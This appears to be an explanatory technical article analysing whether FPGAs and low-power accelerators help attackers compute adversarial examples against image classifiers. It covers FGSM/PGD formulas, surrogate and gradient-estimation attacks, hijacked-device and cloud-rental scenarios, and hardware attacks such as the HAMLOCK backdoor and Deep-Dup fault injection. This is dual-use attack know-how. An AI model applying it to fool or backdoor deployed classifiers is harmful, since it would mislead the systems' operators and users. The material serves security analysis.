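# Generating adversarial attacks on FPGAs and other low-power accelerators

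## Adversarial examples and reconfigurable chips

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs to run neural networks where a graphics card would draw too much power. An attacker could compute the change to an input on their own FPGA or another small low-power chip (the attack device), then use it to try to fool a model that runs elsewhere (the target model).

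### How a small change fools a model

The standard example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original a panda, without much confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered the picture's colour values by .007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon with over 90% confidence (Della Torca, 2025, *Secure and Efficient Deep Learning*), although the two pictures look the same to a person.

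The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x and submits x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker allows, and for images it usually applies to each colour value separately. With a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. Attack programs enforce this limit by clipping, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. A success rate means little without its budget. Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4%, but with a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

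Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such small steps can add up to a different answer by starting from a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network. Suppose the sum has n inputs and the weights have an average size of m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the total rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of .007 raises the sum by about 1,054 times the average weight size. If each value moves in a random direction instead, the changes mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is only about 2.7 times the weight size. (Both figures are for an idealised sum; a real network has many layers and is not linear.) Each value changes by the same amount in both cases, but the attacker uses computation to find the direction that raises the sum.

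### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of the search depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. In the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. Such an attacker can calculate the input gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as each part of the input changes, and use it to decide how to alter the input. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the model's answers. Some models return scores ("panda 0.7, gibbon 0.1"), so the attacker can see that a change helped if the correct label's score falls slightly. Others return only the final label, so the attacker can't see any progress until the label changes. There are many cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

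A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the model's answer. Queries are the scarce resource in black-box attacks, and according to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. But an attacker can also do most of the work on a surrogate model, which they run on the attack device in place of the target. They know everything about the surrogate, so they can use white-box attacks on it and then try the resulting adversarial examples on the target. Each computation of the surrogate's output is called a forward pass, and the attacker can run a million of them without querying the target.

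Attackers build surrogates in different ways. In *AdvScan*, a paper on detecting adversarial examples on small devices, Paul and Zuzak (2026) assume an attacker who queries a model on a microcontroller through its ordinary interface and trains a surrogate on the outputs. Other attackers train several models without querying the target. All of them depend on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target, can differ depending on which of two models is the surrogate. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two digit-recognising networks, one of which had adversarial examples in its training data. Examples made on that network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one, while examples made on the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially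 trained one.

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools a model on many inputs. According to NIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that small universal perturbations exist for image classifiers and carry over between network architectures. Universal perturbations reduce the computation needed per attack, since the attacker computes the pattern once and then only has to add it to each new image.

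Some attackers create adversarial examples without running any optimisation. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images.

### What is inside an FPGA

Most of an FPGA consists of lookup tables. A lookup table stores the output for every combination of its inputs, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains, so it can implement any logic function of those inputs. A table with six inputs has 64 combinations, so 64 bits determine its function. Next to the tables are flip-flops, which each hold one bit between clock ticks, and programmable wiring connects everything. Recent chips contain millions of lookup tables.

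Building multipliers out of lookup tables is wasteful, so manufacturers add dedicated ones, called digital signal processing (DSP) blocks. In one common family, a block multiplies an 18-bit number by a 27-bit number and adds a third of up to 48 bits, according to *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019). This is the operation a neural network needs most, because it multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results to a running total. The chip also has small memories scattered among the logic. *Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science* (2021) gives the sizes as 36 kilobits for an ordinary block RAM and 288 kilobits for the larger UltraRAM.

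To put a neural network on such a chip, a designer assigns the multiplications to DSP blocks, keeps weights and intermediate results in the nearby memories, and wires the output of one stage to the input of the next. The designer also chooses how many copies of each stage to build. More copies allow more arithmetic per clock cycle, until the multipliers or the memory run out. In a pipelined design, one image can be in the third layer while the next is still in the second. Software then translates the design into a configuration file, which sets the tables and the wiring when it is loaded.

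Memory is often the tighter limit. The ZCU102 development board has 2,520 multipliers and 32.1 megabits of block RAM, or about 4 megabytes. (*Latency optimized Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)* (Omidsajedi, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure as 32.1 megabytes, probably by mistake, since the distributor Avnet lists the memory of closely related chips in megabits.) AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 60 million parameters and would need 60 megabytes even at one byte each. Most of its weights would have to be stored in a separate memory chip, and moving data uses far more energy than the arithmetic does, as the survey *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

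An ordinary CPU works through a list of instructions and repeatedly fetches data from memory, which is the bottleneck for neural networks, according to *Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2016). A graphics processor, or GPU, has many arithmetic units in a fixed arrangement, and programmers adapt their algorithms to fit it. Fixed-function AI chips are even less flexible. Google's TPU, for example, has a 256 by 256 grid of arithmetic units that can't be rewired after fabrication. An FPGA is somewhat slower and less compact than a fixed chip, but its owner can build a circuit for a specific network and precision, then replace it with another later.

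### Rounding the numbers

Much of the saving comes from reducing precision. Researchers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. Quantization stores those numbers at lower precision, often as 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. Each weight is divided by a step size and rounded. With a step of 0.01, 0.374 becomes 37.4 and then 37, and −0.052 becomes −5. The network treats these integers as 0.37 and −0.05, so the errors are 0.004 and 0.002. Any weight above 1.27 is stored as 127, so the designer has to consider this limit when choosing the step size.

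Eight-bit storage takes a quarter of the memory of 32-bit storage and, by Forcha and colleagues' estimate, reduces accuracy by less than half a percent. They acknowledge that evidence on such trade-offs is thin, since at most two of the 25 hardware studies they reviewed measured compression and accuracy against a common baseline. Engineers can round the stored values after training, which is simpler, or train the network with the rounding in place, which usually preserves more accuracy.

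Rounding complicates making adversarial examples because it applies to inputs and intermediate results as well as weights. With a step of 0.01, a change from 0.371 to 0.374 disappears because both values are stored as 37, while a smaller change from 0.374 to 0.376 becomes a full step, from 37 to 38. A quantized surrogate therefore responds to tiny perturbations differently from the full-precision model it came from.

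### A ready-made processor or a custom circuit

There are two common ways to run a quantized network on an FPGA. The quicker one is to load a processor that somebody else has designed. AMD, which now owns the FPGA maker Xilinx, supplies one called the Deep Learning Processing Unit, or DPU. It is a block of programmable logic with its own instruction set, built for image networks. AMD's *Architecture of the DPUCZDX8G* (2023) lists eight sizes for one chip family, from B512 to B4096, the largest of which performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle. AMD says a version for its Versal chips supports GoogLeNet, the network that misclassified the panda as a gibbon, and most other well-known image classifiers.

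Omidsajedi and colleagues followed the procedure on a ZCU102 board with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They converted the trained weights to integers, used AMD's compiler to turn the network into a file of DPU instructions, and wrote a Linux program that fed in the images from the board's ordinary processor cores. The weights stayed in external memory and streamed into the chip as needed. In a timed run of 2,000 images, one B4096 core classified 88.5 images per second at 9.97 watts, and three cores classified 205.4 per second at 22.86 watts. Dividing power by speed gives about 0.11 joules per image in both cases.

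They ran the same network on a GPU cluster. In their fastest run, four RTX A6000 cards classified 1,886 images per second at 899 watts, or 0.48 joules per image. That was about nine times the speed of the three-core FPGA, but it used over four times as much energy per image. The GPUs did much worse at the small batch sizes used for the main comparison, mostly because the cards were badly underused. These measurements were made on real hardware, but they cover only ordinary image classification, not adversarial attacks.

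The slower way is to generate a circuit for only one network. FINN, a framework that Umuroglu and colleagues published in 2017, does this. Its original version quantized networks to one bit, so every weight and every intermediate value is either +1 or −1. The product of two values is then +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. For example, if the weights are +1, −1, +1, +1 and the inputs are +1, −1, −1, +1, three of the four pairs match and one differs, so the sum of the products is 3 − 1 = 2. The chip can compute this by comparing bits and counting matches, which requires lookup tables but no multipliers.

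Forcha and colleagues give FINN's result as 12.3 million images per second at 21 watts, which would be under two millionths of a joule per image. This second-hand figure is for MNIST, a collection of tiny pictures of handwritten digits, on which the network was 95.8% accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy was 80.1%. FINN's result isn't comparable with the ResNet-50 result because the two networks do vastly different amounts of work.

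For an attacker, the practical difference may be how long it takes to switch networks. The DPU only needs a recompiled file, which takes minutes, while FINN has to rebuild the circuit for any change to the model or its precision, which takes hours. An attacker who wants to try a dozen surrogates would probably prefer the DPU, but one who plans to run a single small surrogate an enormous number of times might accept FINN's longer build. Both tools are designed to run forward passes for inference, not to supply the input gradient that a white-box attack relies on.

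Perturbations cost computation, and an FPGA can supply some kinds of computation cheaply, quickly and at low power. Does that help the attacker?

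## The threat model: a device used as a tool against other models

A threat model is a list of assumptions about what an attacker wants, what they know about the target model and how they can reach it. Whether low-power computation helps the attacker depends on these assumptions. The only defining condition of the threat model considered here is that the attack device computes a perturbation to be used against a different system.

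The attack device has to do at least part of the search for the perturbation, and the target has to receive the result through its ordinary input, like any other image. The attacker leaves the target's weights, software and chip alone. (Someone who can alter those probably has easier ways to get a wrong answer.)

Research on edge devices, which run a model locally instead of sending data to a data centre, often treats the device as the target of an attack rather than the attacker's tool. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, from disabling one device to gaining access to a network of them, and by the attacker's level of access to the device, from ordinary software requests to probing the inside of the chip. Because the edge device is the victim in this scheme, there is no obvious place for an attacker who uses a small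 board at home to compute attacks and never touches anyone else's device.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Stopping a classifier from recognising a panda is generally easier than making it label the panda an ostrich. The attacker also has to decide how often the attack must work. If the transfer rate is 20%, someone with a single attempt at a camera has a 20% chance of success, while someone who can upload ten different altered photographs has about an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent. They may well not be, since examples made on the same surrogate can fail for the same reason.

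What the attacker knows about the target determines which surrogate they can run. If they have the target's exact weights, perhaps because the maker published them, they can run a copy that differs from the target only in rounding and other hardware details. If they know only that the target recognises road signs, they have to train or download another road-sign model and rely on its adversarial examples transferring to the target.

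An attacker's access includes both how inputs reach the target model and what output the attacker can see. If a website accepts photographs, its model may receive exactly the pixel values the attacker chose, unless the site resizes or compresses the images. With a camera, the light, lens and viewing angle all distort the perturbation. The target may also limit the number of queries or return nothing the attacker can see, but these limits matter less to an attacker who develops the perturbation on a surrogate model.

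The attacker's control over the attack device varies widely. The owner of an FPGA can reconfigure the whole chip and load any model that fits, while someone who has broken into a smart camera may only be able to run models through the manufacturer's software. The attacker also has a limited budget of time, energy and money, separate from the perturbation budget.

### Owning, carrying or renting the hardware

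In the simplest case, an attacker buys an FPGA board and works at home. They can spend a month trying different surrogates and precisions and discard whatever fails. No provider has a record of the job, and the target's owner sees nothing until the first altered input arrives. But the attacker needs a surrogate that resembles the target, and to tailor a perturbation to one input, they need that input in advance. This is easy if they plan to upload their own file, such as a scanned document, but much harder with a security camera, because they can't know in advance exactly what it will see. An attacker with mains power and no deadline could do the same work on a gaming PC, so the FPGA offers them little beyond a possible saving on electricity.

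Low power matters more when the attacker has to carry the device. A battery-powered board near the target could photograph the scene, compute a perturbation for it and deliver the result before the scene changed. The attacker would need a way to put the perturbation in front of the sensor, for example a projector or a screen, and they would need to be quick. One processor core on the board that Omidsajedi and colleagues timed needed about 11 milliseconds per image. At that rate an attack that took 1,000 forward passes of the same network would last about 11 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 150 metres. (This is a calculation from their classification speed. They did not run an attack.)

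An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and carry only the result, so the deadline doesn't apply to it. Computing a perturbation on the spot is therefore worthwhile only when a stored one doesn't work well enough and a new one would be ready in time.

An attacker could rent FPGAs instead of buying them. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) reports that Amazon's second-generation cloud FPGAs, the EC2 F2 family, became generally available in December 2024 and have since reached more regions. It also names VMAccel as a vendor of storage drives with built-in FPGAs. The attacker could rent several FPGAs at once, run a surrogate on all of them and stop paying when the job was done. They would need an account, a means of payment and a design that the provider accepts, and the provider might keep records that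 could be traced to them.

Low power does little directly for an attacker who rents an FPGA, because the provider supplies the electricity. A customer who only wants computation can also rent GPUs, so the FPGA is the better choice only if it runs the surrogate faster or for less money.

### Taking over somebody else's device

An attacker could also run the computation on a third party's device, such as a camera or an industrial controller. The owner pays for the hardware and electricity, and an investigator who traces the attack may identify only the owner. The device may also provide an unusually good surrogate model. If a manufacturer installs the same model on every camera it sells, one captured camera contains the model that runs on all the others.

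All this depends on the attacker first taking over the device. Toohey, in *How edge AI is changing embedded system security*, mentions that the US government identified four botnets (networks of hijacked devices, each under one operator's control) targeting millions of devices in March 2026. It is therefore reasonable to assume that some attackers can take over small devices in bulk. Toohey doesn't say whether the targeted devices had AI accelerators.

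The evidence about accelerators themselves is better. *Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) examined seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. It found that a malicious application could trick six of them into performing privileged operations that the application lacked permission to perform itself, which security researchers call a confused deputy attack. The paper reports that the problem affects over 128 system-on-chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The vendors have acknowledged the findings, which are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-66425.

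In slides also titled *Speed Kills*, Danduri blames shortcuts that designers took for speed. On the main processor, the operating system keeps a separate map of memory for each program, so one program can't normally read or overwrite another's data. The accelerator in the slides has one map for all programs and no record of which program sent which command. It also shares memory with applications and the core of the operating system, which saves time on every request. To exploit this, an attacker must already have a malicious or compromised application running on the device.

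None of this shows that anyone has generated adversarial examples on a captured device. Danduri and Machiry studied whether an application could exceed its permissions, and their abstract reports no attack on another model. An attacker wouldn't need the flaw to run a surrogate model on the accelerator, since any application that can send the accelerator work could, in principle, do that. The flaw might be more useful for learning about the target, because an application that can read other programs' memory could perhaps copy a model that one of them is running, then use the copy against other devices. This is speculation, and the abstract doesn't describe such a step.

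Danduri and Machiry propose a defence that validates the accelerator's operations on demand. In a simulator, it added about 15% to the running time. Even if the defence worked perfectly, an intruder who had taken over the device by another route could still use its accelerator.

### Attacks in which the hardware has another role

Many papers involve an FPGA, a neural network and an attacker without meeting the defining condition. In *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020), for example, the attacker and the victim are two customers sharing one FPGA. The attacker fills their part of the chip with circuits that draw as much power as possible. When these switch on, the supply voltage dips and signals across the chip slow down, including those that carry the victim's weights in from the memory chip. The victim's circuit then reads one packet of weights twice, and the duplicate replaces the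 packet that should have followed.

The attacker chooses which packets to disturb by trying candidates and keeping the most damaging ones, a search that needs no gradients. Rakin and colleagues tested the attack on a hardware prototype. With 20 faults among the 23 million weight packets of ResNet-50, they made the network misclassify every ostrich picture they attacked. A single fault ruined MobileNetV2, a much smaller network.

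Deep-Dup falls outside the threat model because the attacker damages the model and leaves the ostrich pictures unaltered. Rakin and colleagues make much the same distinction between external adversaries, who work through a model's inputs, and those who inject faults into the model itself. Deep-Dup also falls outside because the attacker's circuits on the shared chip are there to waste power, not to compute a perturbation.

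Deep-Dup also needs a victim on the same chip, which is hard to arrange at present. An attack by Etim and colleagues, which reconstructs a victim's input images from tiny changes in a shared FPGA's power supply, has the same requirement. They demonstrated it on a small development board, with a victim that ran only the first layer of a network, and they acknowledge that Amazon still gives each cloud FPGA to one customer at a time. That policy doesn't hinder an attacker who rents an FPGA to run a surrogate, because they don't need another customer on the chip.

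*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo et al., 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and a chip. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a system give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small red square. The attacker adjusts the model so that at most three neurons produce unusually high values when the square is present. The model on its own still classifies the picture correctly. But a small circuit hidden in the chip monitors those neurons, and when their values jump, another circuit adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

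Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the simplest version of the backdoor succeeded on every triggered image across four test datasets, while the model alone misclassified fewer than 1% of them. In estimates from commercial chip-design software, the extra circuitry took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area. The increase in power use was also small for two of the three designs, but reached a few percent for one version of the third.

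HAMLOCK uses an altered input, but it is outside the threat model because the attacker plants the weakness that the red square triggers beforehand. They don't have to search for a perturbation that exploits the model as its owner trained it, but they do need access to the supply chain, for instance at the chip factory or in the process that generates an FPGA's configuration file. An owner can avoid HAMLOCK by buying from a trustworthy supplier, but this doesn't stop an attacker who generates adversarial inputs on their own board using a surrogate model.

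Universal perturbations injected inside the victim's device are harder to classify. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who makes such a perturbation in advance and stores it in the memory of, say, a self-driving car's computer. Malware or a hidden circuit then mixes the stored pattern into each camera image just before the network's first layer, so a detector that checks images at their source misses it. The attacker needs to know only what kind of task the model performs, but the malware needs administrator-level access to the device. Sadi and colleagues demonstrated the attack by simulating the software and the accelerator circuit together, but did not run it on a physical chip.

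This case is borderline because the attacker could compute the perturbation on their own FPGA, which meets half of the condition, but would have to tamper with the victim to deliver it. An attacker with administrator access could presumably just change the model's answer. The best reason to use a perturbation instead is stealth, since the model in this scenario is authentic and an inspection of its weights should find nothing.

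Physical measurement can help an attacker without altering the victim. Before a classifier gives its answer, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A device that reports only the winning label hides these scores, but its chip gives off electromagnetic signals that depend on the data it is processing. Researchers have used such signals to recover the logits for a chosen input, without relying on a particular network architecture. From these logits, the attacker can estimate the input gradient and make an adversarial example.

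The victim receives that example through its ordinary input, with its model and chip unaltered, so the delivery fits the threat model. But the attacker has to get close enough to measure the chip, which takes much more access than a remote attacker has. Another problem is that the victim's chip runs every forward pass. To estimate the gradient, the attacker changes the input slightly, queries the victim and compares the logits, while the attack device only has to decode the measurements and choose the next input. A fast accelerator would become useful if the attacker trained a surrogate model on the recovered logits and ran the search on that model.

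## What an attack computes and which chips can run it

An attacker can calculate a surrogate model's input gradient to find which way to change each pixel. This requires a backward pass through the network, from the last layer to the first. Many low-power chips can only run a network forwards, so an attacker using one has to do part of the calculation on another processor or choose an attack that doesn't need the gradient.

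### Turning a gradient into a perturbation

Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, which is high when a model with weights θ gives a poor answer for an input x whose correct label is y. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each colour value in the image. A positive entry means that raising the value raises the loss, and the size of the entry gives the rate. Goodfellow and colleagues based a one-line attack on this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

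x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns positive entries into +1 and negative ones into −1, so every value moves by the whole budget ε. Throwing away the sizes may look wasteful, but it follows from how the budget works. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each entry multiplied by the change in its value. The budget limits each value separately, so an entry of 0.001 doesn't compete with an entry of 0.9, and the attacker gets the largest sum by moving both as far as they can. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t calculates the loss for t and subtracts, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

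x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

For logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum followed by a fixed curve, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so some of the signs calculated at x may be wrong by the end of the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's designers wanted speed, not the smallest possible perturbation, and that several smaller steps give better results.

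Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack with smaller steps as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. (The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, the step is 2 and a colour value starts at 120. Four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the value can go back down, which FGSM doesn't allow. Attackers often start PGD from a random point inside the budget, so that different runs explore different perturbations.

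### One step, in numbers

A network with two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden units is enough to show what a PGD step involves.

In the forward pass, the first unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ = 5 and the second computes x₂ − x₁ = −2. Each unit then applies a ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the outputs are 5 and 0. Suppose the loss is three times the first output plus the second, which makes it 15. A real classifier would compute its loss from the scores for all the classes, but the remaining steps would be the same.

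Now the errors go back layer by layer. The loss changes by 3 per unit of change in the first output and by 1 per unit of change in the second, so the errors start at 3 and 1. The first ReLU passed its input through unchanged, so its error stays 3. The second ReLU output 0, and a small change in its input would not affect the loss, so its error becomes 0. Multiplying the remaining error by the weights that connect the first unit to the inputs, 2 and −1, gives an input gradient of (6, −3).

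The signs are +1 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, x₁ rises to 3.1 and x₂ falls to 0.9. If the budget is 0.25, both changes are within it, so the projection does not alter them. A new forward pass gives 5.3 and 0, so the loss has risen from 15 to 15.9. On the third step x₁ would reach 3.3, and the projection would bring it back to 3.25.

### What the attacker can leave out

Training this network requires the same forward pass and the same backward pass of errors, but also a calculation of how to change the weights. For the first unit, multiplying its error of 3 by the inputs, 3 and 1, gives weight gradients of 9 and 3. Raihan and Aamodt (2020), in *Sparse Weight Activation Training*, write a layer's input gradient and weight gradient as separate functions. Both depend on the error that arrives from the next layer. The input gradient also depends on the layer's weights, while the weight gradient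 also depends on the values that entered the layer during the forward pass.

The attacker changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, so the chip never has to compute weight gradients. This saves arithmetic. It also saves memory, because the chip doesn't have to keep every layer's values for the backward pass. For a ReLU, it only has to store one bit per input value, recording whether it was positive. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values produces 65,536 numbers, which take up 256 kilobytes at 32 bits each or 64 kilobytes at 8 bits. Storing one bit for each takes only 8 kilobytes. *Hardware Accelerator for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Neural Networks* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes A3, a simulated accelerator that stores these bits and is designed around fixed weights.

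Max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest number in each small patch, is almost as easy to reverse. The error goes back to the largest number, and the others get zero. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) notes that only the position of the largest number needs to be stored. For a two-by-two patch, this takes two bits.

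The saving is smaller for other kinds of network. The slope of a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid, varies with its input, so the chip has to keep a number for each unit instead of a bit. Transformers, which are used for images as well as text, multiply computed values by each other in their attention layers, and the chip needs those values to send errors back through the multiplication.

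### Counting the operations

Let F be the number of multiplications and additions in one forward pass. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016), sending errors back through a convolutional network takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and calculating the weight gradients takes the same again. Per image, then:

- FGSM takes about 2F, one forward pass and one pass for the errors.
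- PGD with k steps takes about 2kF. Twenty steps come to 40F, or 41F if the attacker runs the finished image once more to check it.
- A training step takes about 3F.

So an attack step takes about two thirds as many operations as a training step. The research organisation Epoch AI likewise finds that, in deep convolutional networks trained on large batches, the backward pass (errors and weight gradients together) almost always takes close to twice as many operations as the forward pass. When Epoch AI tried to confirm this by measurement, its tool overcounted operations in some cases and undercounted them in others. After correcting these errors, it concluded that the ratio was very likely two to one in its setup.

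The ratio depends on the network's depth. Training doesn't need the gradient of the image, so it stops sending errors back once they reach the first layer's output, but an attack has to continue to the pixels. *Feed-Forward Optimization With Delayed Feedback for Neural Network Training* (2023) gives exact formulas for fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. For a digit recogniser with 784 inputs, 100 units in the middle and 10 outputs, a forward pass takes 78,400 + 1,000 = 79,400 multiply-adds. An attack step takes exactly twice that, 158,800. A training step sends errors back through only the small second layer and takes 159,800 before it updates the weights, so the attack saves almost no arithmetic on this network. Updating the weights adds another 79,400, but a trainer who processes images in batches does this once per batch. In a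 network with fifty layers, the first layer is usually a small part of the total, so stopping early makes little difference.

The count also assumes that a layer needs the same amount of computation in the forward and backward passes. Some convolutional layers shrink the image by moving their filters two pixels at a time, so the output has half the height and width of the input. *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (2024) uses the size of the layer's input to count the operations in one of the two backward convolutions, and the size of its output for the other. If the input gradient is the one counted by input size, as the dimensions suggest, it would take four times as many multiplications as the forward pass in such a layer. Most of the extra multiplications are by zero, and a well-designed circuit can skip them.

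Equal operation counts don't guarantee equal time or energy either. A chip that streams its weights from external memory has to fetch them once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, which needs them in a different order because it propagates errors from outputs to inputs. If the memory layout suits only the forward order, the backward pass will be slower even though the arithmetic is the same.

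### Chips that only run forwards

An inference-only accelerator has the multipliers that a backward pass needs, but no way to use them for one. Its software normally discards each layer's results once the next layer has used them, so by the end of the forward pass there is no record of which ReLUs let their inputs through. The instruction set may have no operation for masking errors with such a record, or for sending an error back to the largest value in a pooling patch. The compiler turns a trained network into a program that computes a label from an image, with no option to compute a gradient.

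Some of this is a matter of software. Sending errors back through a convolutional layer is also a convolution, with each filter rotated 180 degrees and the input and output channels swapped. An attacker might therefore be able to compile the backward pass as if it were a second network, if the chip can output the intermediate results and multiply two arrays element by element. The errors would also lose detail at the chip's low precision. The owner of an FPGA could instead design a circuit that includes a backward pass, but someone who has taken over a smart camera has to use the accelerator already in it.

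They can still run the backward pass on an ordinary processor, which most such devices contain. The benefit is limited by Amdahl's law, which Raihan and Aamodt cite for training and which says that the part of a job that isn't accelerated limits the overall speedup. Suppose the forward and backward passes each take one second on the CPU, and the accelerator makes the forward pass ten times faster. The step then takes 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 seconds instead of 2, which is about 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast accelerator could only double the speed.

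In practice the gain could be smaller or zero. The CPU needs the ReLU record and the pooling positions before it can send the errors back. If the accelerator doesn't supply them, the CPU has to repeat the forward pass, and the step takes 2.1 seconds, slightly longer than with no accelerator. Transferring them from the accelerator to the CPU also takes time.

The split saves more time when an attack needs many forward passes for each backward pass. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* mentions that an attacker who has found an adversarial example with FGSM can then search for a smaller ε that still works. Every candidate ε uses the same gradient signs, so an attack that tries eight of them needs nine forward passes and one backward pass in total. This would take ten seconds on the CPU in this example and 1.9 seconds with the accelerator, which is about five times faster.

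### Measuring the slope instead of calculating it

An attacker who can't run a backward pass at all can still find the gradient by experiment. They raise one colour value slightly, run the network, lower the value by the same amount, and run it again. Writing eᵢ for a change in the i-th value alone and h for a small number, the i-th entry of the gradient is roughly

[L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

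This is a central difference, and *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) bases an attack on it. The attack queries a target that returns scores. Della Torca criticises attacks of this kind because they need so many queries that they are slow and easy to detect. Running the attack on a surrogate removes the risk of detection but still requires the computation.

Estimating the gradient takes two forward passes for each colour value. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 passes, and twenty PGD steps would take 122,880. A backward pass gives the exact gradient for about 2F. For Inception-v3, a large classifier whose inputs are 299 by 299 pixels, Chen and colleagues report that one estimated gradient takes 536,406 passes.

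Chen and colleagues avoided estimating full gradients. In each round, ZOO picks 128 colour values at random, estimates the slope for each with two forward passes (256 in total), and changes those values. For large images, they also searched for a small perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to full size. With both methods, the attack ran on a graphics card and made Inception-v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 images, with a limit of 1,500 rounds and about 20 minutes for each image. Those rounds use at most 384,000 forward passes, fewer than estimating a single full gradient would take. But the perturbations were about three times as large as those from a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which succeeded on every image.

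Targeted attacks on large images are much harder. Chen and colleagues chose a picture of a bagel on which their ordinary attack had failed and tried to make Inception-v3 label it a grand piano. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million forward passes, and the whole run took more than four hours. It started with the 32 by 32 perturbation and later moved to finer ones. Without this gradual refinement, the attack failed.

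On a low-precision chip, the size of h also matters. Chen and colleagues used 0.0001 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. An accelerator that accepts only 8-bit inputs would round x + h·eᵢ and x − h·eᵢ to the same image and return the same loss for both, so the estimated slope would be zero. The attacker would have to set h to at least one full level.

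### Random directions and blocks

The central difference also works when the whole image changes at once. If v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, two forward passes, at x + h·v and x − h·v, measure how steeply the loss rises along v. It takes two passes whether the image has 3,000 values or 300,000. The attacker can repeat this for, say, 50 random patterns, multiply each pattern by its slope and add up the results, which takes 100 forward passes instead of 6,144.

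The estimate is very rough. Fifty random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions capture on average only about 1.6% of the squared length of the true gradient. A step along the estimate still tends to raise the loss, but by less than a step along the true gradient, so the attacker needs more steps. The estimate is useful because the attacker needs only a direction that raises the loss, not an accurate gradient. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

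Changing pixels in blocks reduces the number of dimensions. If all the pixels in each four by four square change together, a 32 by 32 image has only 64 squares. With three colours, that makes 192 values to test, and a full set of central differences takes 384 forward passes. The attacker can't use perturbations with finer detail, and for some images there may be no coarse perturbation within the budget that works.

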